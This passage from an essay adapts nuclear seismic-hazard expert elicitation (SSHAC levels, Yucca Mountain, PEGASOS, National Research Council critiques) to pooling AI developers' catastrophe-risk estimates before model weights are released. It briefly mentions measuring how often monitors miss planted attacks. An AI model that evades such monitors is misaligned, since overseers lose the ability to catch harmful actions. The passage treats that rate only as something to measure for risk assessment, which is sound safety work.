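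The committee considered this a more realistic goal than agreement on the science. Even after long discussions at its workshops, ground-motion experts chose different models when they could pick only one, but their weights were remarkably similar when they could divide weight among all the models. Two AI developers might likewise favour different theories of how a model could cause a catastrophe, but roughly agree on how much weight to give each theory.

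### Equal and unequal weights

The committee preferred to weight experts equally, but only if they were equally credible and either independent or dependent on each other to the same degree. The experts should also be a fair sample of the wider community. Real independence is nearly impossible in a small field, so *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998) recommends making the experts' information overlap as much as possible.

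This makes equal weights easier to defend but adds no independent evidence, so AI developers that followed this advice should still keep their estimates from before the discussion.

The committee allowed unequal weights for outliers, meaning experts whose views are far from everyone else's and who can't support those views with data or reasoning that the others find solid. One earlier study had included an expert who was certain that the north-eastern United States would have earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the damage scale. If a panel has five members but only one in a hundred experts in the field would agree with the outlier, the committee would give the outlier's view a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5. In the invented case with four low estimates and one high one, this would lower the mean from 21 times the majority's figure to twice that figure.

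The same change would reverse the result for the five developers. If E's weight fell to 1/100 and the others shared the rest equally, the arithmetic pool would drop from 6.8% to 3.7%, below the limit of 5%. This is why the second condition matters. E's estimate might be an outlier because E has run a test that nobody else has, in which case a survey of the field would not show whether E is right.

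The committee also advises against spending time on experts whose hazard estimates are unusually low, since they barely affect the mean. An integrator who follows this advice will reduce the weight of high outliers but not low ones. Each decision may be sensible, but together they tend to lower the combined estimate. A group considering an irreversible step should test the evidence for A's 0.1% as strictly as the evidence for E's 20%.

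### The National Research Council's criticisms

A National Research Council panel reviewed the guidance at the regulator's request. In its *Summary and Conclusions*, it praised the facilitated workshops and the separation of experts' roles, but doubted that experts could assess the views of the whole informed community. It also found the statistics sometimes more sophisticated than the data justified, and thought that an integrator's judgement might be at least as valid as the committee's formulas. The full procedure would be so costly that it was likely to be used only for major critical facilities.

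The panel also objected to the committee's sharp line between randomness in nature and experts' lack of knowledge. The National Research Council's *Treatment of Uncertainty* argues that the line depends on how analysts choose to write their models, and that this choice changes the median but not the mean.

Suppose one analyst treats damaging earthquakes near a site as random events with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000. Another thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the site has a hidden fault, with a yearly chance of such an earthquake of 1 in 1,000 if the fault exists and zero if it doesn't. The mean of both estimates is 1 in 10,000, but the first analyst's median is also 1 in 10,000, while the second's is zero. A regulator that relied on medians would treat the site as dangerous or safe depending on how the analyst modeled the risk.

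This is a serious objection to the Department of Energy's remedy of switching to medians. It applies equally to AI, where much of the risk may come from a few unlikely possibilities that would be very dangerous if real.

The panel suggested, as one option, showing decision makers each expert's mean hazard, so they could see whether their decision would change if a different expert were right. It also argued for extra caution when an estimate might change during a plant's life. If the estimated hazard rises above the legal limit, the owner may have to strengthen the plant at great expense, but if it falls, the owner gains little. The argument is even stronger for published model weights, because nobody can retrofit them.

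### Yucca Mountain and PEGASOS

The Department of Energy used the most demanding level of the guidance at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed site for permanent nuclear waste storage. Six teams of three experts assessed the earthquake sources and the chance that faults would shift the ground there. Seven experts, working individually, assessed ground motion. Budnitz and colleagues explain that a team can cover a question that spans several disciplines, such as geology and seismology, but a strong personality may dominate it.

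The selection rules required each source expert to give up the role of advocate and explain their reasoning in open workshops. The project could remove anyone who became a proponent of a single theory, kept arriving unprepared or was hostile to colleagues. AI developers could adopt similar rules, but they would need to state them before anyone gave an estimate. Otherwise a majority could remove someone for giving a high risk estimate and claim that the reason was bad conduct.

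Switzerland used the same level for PEGASOS, a study of its four nuclear plant sites published in 2004. The study's sharpest critic, Klügel, worked for one of the plants. In *Expert Judgement Methods* (2005), he argued that the study's results could not be used for decisions. In his view, the procedure led to such wide ranges of risk that a plant might as well ask experts for an upper and a lower limit and skip the analysis. He also complained that the study had used different reference ground conditions from comparable studies, which made it hard to check its results against theirs.

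His deeper objection was to the aim of representing the scientific community. Many people believing something doesn't make it true, so he wanted experts' estimates tested against observations, as in Cooke's classical model. This is a fair criticism where observations exist. He also wrote, mistakenly, that the guidance didn't require a specialist in turning experts' beliefs into consistent probabilities. The 1997 document says the facilitating team should include one.

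Klügel's employer had an interest in a lower estimate, which is a reason to check his arguments but not to dismiss them. Later comparisons suggest that the wide ranges were not unique to PEGASOS. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas (2026), in *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*, cite an analysis of five studies of Beznau, another Swiss plant. Two were Level 4 studies, PEGASOS and its 2013 successor. For a given yearly probability, the shaking at the 84th percentile of their estimates was roughly two to three times that at the 16th. The other three studies, two national and one regional, had similar ranges. The similarity doesn't show that PEGASOS got the level of hazard right.

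### Later guidance and evidence on stability

In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked every US nuclear plant to re-evaluate its earthquake hazard, according to the commission's *Implications of Updated Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Estimates*. The plants used Level 3 studies. Those in the central and eastern states could start from a shared model of earthquake sources, which drew on records and geological evidence from 1568 to 2008, according to PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants*.

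The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also issued new practical guidance in 2012 and replaced it in 2018 with *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*. The 2018 guidelines strengthen the rules for Level 3, set out what Levels 1 and 2 require, and explain when to revise or replace an old study. They define the target as the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", whereas the committee had originally wanted the interpretations that the informed community would hold. The new wording puts more weight on whether a view is defensible than on how many people hold it, which partly addresses the objections from Klügel and the National Research Council.

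The original committee hoped results would stay stable for five to ten years unless important new evidence appeared. The sponsors also wanted organisations that applied the method independently to get comparable results. The evidence on this is mixed. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas compared 30 assessments of individual sites, 14 of which had followed the guidance. The level of study had little effect on how much uncertainty an assessment reported, though reported uncertainty varied more among assessments that hadn't followed the guidance.

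More consistent ranges are an improvement, but they don't prove the estimates are accurate. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas warn that analysts may anchor on the amount of uncertainty in earlier studies. A stronger test would have two teams study the same site without seeing each other's work, as Livermore and EPRI did more or less by accident. AI developers could include this test in their procedure by giving the same evidence to two separate panels. If one panel reported 1% and the other 10%, the developers would know their procedure wasn't yet reliable enough to support a limit of 5%.

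The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also act without settling which risk estimate is best, as long as all the estimates lead to the same decision. In one review of plant safety, its staff calculated the risk of reactor damage with three sets of hazard curves, from EPRI, Livermore and the US Geological Survey.

### How AI developers' situation differs

A nuclear plant's owner needs the regulator to accept its hazard estimate, so it can't simply leave a study that starts to look unfavourable. Companies could silently leave METR's joint assessment of AI risks, and no authority requires AI developers to produce a pooled estimate before they publish weights. Developers could partly make up for this by promising in advance to wait for the panel's result and by letting the coordinator announce any withdrawal.

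Earthquake experts also have centuries of records, and small earthquakes help them estimate the frequency of large ones. Nobody has established a similar relationship between minor AI incidents and catastrophes. Developers can still check their estimates of the more common steps toward a catastrophe, such as how often monitors miss planted attacks, but not of the catastrophe itself.

Most scientists on an earthquake panel don't own the plant whose safety they are judging, but an AI developer owns its model, so it is a natural advocate for the model and a poor choice to evaluate it. The nuclear approach suggests that developers should present their evidence and estimates to outside experts, who would then give their own probabilities. A group could compare the outsiders' pooled estimate with the developers' and hold back if either exceeded the group's limit.

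An integrator combining AI developers' estimates would need to have less freedom than one in an earthquake study. Budnitz and colleagues criticise sponsors who fix a formula in advance, because it may not suit the experts' answers. Commercial rivals still need a fixed formula for the main result, so that nobody can choose the weights after seeing the estimates. The integrator could publish a second estimate based on judgement and explain why it differs, but should be able to use it only to delay a release.

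The hardest advantage to reproduce is the time that earthquake experts have. The committee took four years just to write its guidance, and the hazard at a site changes little while experts study it. METR expected the abilities of AI agents to change significantly within months, so a panel that started from nothing for each AI model could finish after that model was obsolete. A faster way might be to follow the example of the shared earthquake model for the central and eastern states. A standing panel could maintain a common model of how a release might lead to catastrophe, and update only the parts that a new AI model's test results affect. If those results don't fit the common model, the panel should rebuild it before anyone releases the weights.
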